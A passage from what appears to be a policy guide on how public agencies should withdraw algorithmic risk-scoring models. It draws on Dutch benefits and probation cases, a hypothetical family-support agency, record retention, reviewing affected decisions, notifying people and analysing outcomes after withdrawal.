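Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk profiling altogether, without waiting for the ban it has called for (van Trigt, 2026). These cases make that position understandable, but withdrawing a model can also take help away from people. The Dutch benefits agency uses one to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of whom the agency had found through the model.

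In May 2025 the Court of Audit, which examines government spending, reported serious flaws in this system. For example, fraud investigators could read the notes advisers made of their conversations with parents. The agency was still using the model in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). Blocking the investigators' access to the notes would fix that problem without ending the offer of help. If the agency withdraws the model, it will need another way to find these parents.

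### Keep the faulty version

An agency that has decided to withdraw a score should copy everything before anyone repairs the software. That includes the case log, every version of the model, and the code that produced the published test results. Without the version history, the inspectorate could not have dated the probation faults to 2018. Amsterdam was far more open than most cities, but when it reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases.

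Privacy law may limit how long the agency can keep personal records. The agency can restrict access to a few named people and set a deletion date after the last review and the final analysis. Deleting everything on the day of the withdrawal would protect people's privacy but destroy evidence they might need to challenge a decision.

### Return to the fallback procedure

The family-support agency's caseworkers would then read all 50 files a month again, and the agency needs to find the staff time before the scores disappear. Its software should also hide old scores from caseworkers or mark them as withdrawn, because a caseworker who opens a file next year and sees "24%" may still be influenced by it.

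If an agency is withdrawing a model because it doubts the model's benefit, and not because it has evidence of harm, it can remove the scores from its offices in random order over a few months. This reversed stepped-wedge trial would show whether decisions change when the scores disappear and, if the steps are long enough, whether early outcomes change too.

### Review the decisions that a wrong score may have influenced

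The Dutch state secretary told parliament that nobody can now establish whether OxRec's faults led to different advice, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed. This is probably true of any single case, but if the service has kept the inputs, it can recalculate every score, list the people whose category was wrong, and have someone reassess those still in custody or under supervision. It could also check whether people whose category was too high received stricter advice than similar people whose category was right, as researchers did with the faulty scores in Allegheny County. That comparison would have to account for the faults not affecting people at random.

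Suppose the family-support agency discovers after 18 months that its software ignored some earlier referrals. It has scored 900 families, and recalculation changes the scores of 60. Of these, 14 had been wrongly placed below the threshold and five wrongly placed above it. A caseworker should read the files of the 14 within days, beginning with the youngest children, and offer a visit where there is still a need. The agency doesn't need to correct anything for the five families it visited because of a wrong score, since the visits were meant as help. In a fraud system, the agency would instead begin with people it had investigated or penalised because their scores were too high.

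### Tell the people concerned

The agency should write to anyone whose case may have gone wrong, because a notice on a website is not enough. It should explain that it used a score, what was wrong with the score, whether the fault could have affected the decision, and how to ask for a new decision. A motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, called on the government to go further and always tell people when it has used automated risk selection on them. An agency that already did this would find it much easier to reach people after a fault.

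A caseworker should phone the 14 families before any letter arrives, because a family that learns it was "wrongly scored as low risk" for foster care may fear that officials are coming for its children. The agency should also correct its entry in the public register on the same day, replacing its hopes from before the launch with its findings.

### Keep following the outcomes

A trial can continue after the agency withdraws the score. Suppose the family-support agency stops after enrolling 900 of its planned 1,800 families, with 450 in each group. It analyzes those families in their original groups and collects outcomes until the last family enrolled has been followed for 36 months. If 8% of the score group and 10% of the comparison group have a placement, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of 5.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.7, so the agency could not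 tell whether the score had reduced or increased placements. But if the score had done serious harm by raising placements to 16%, the interval would run from a rise of 1.6 points to a rise of 10.4, and the agency would know that it had been right to stop.

Where the law still allows it, the agency can also keep scoring new families in a silent run to learn how accurate the model is under the fallback procedure. An agency that withdrew its model because it had no legal basis would have to stop scoring families. It could still count how many of the families that caseworkers choose without scores later have a child in foster care, and how many of the families they turn away later do.
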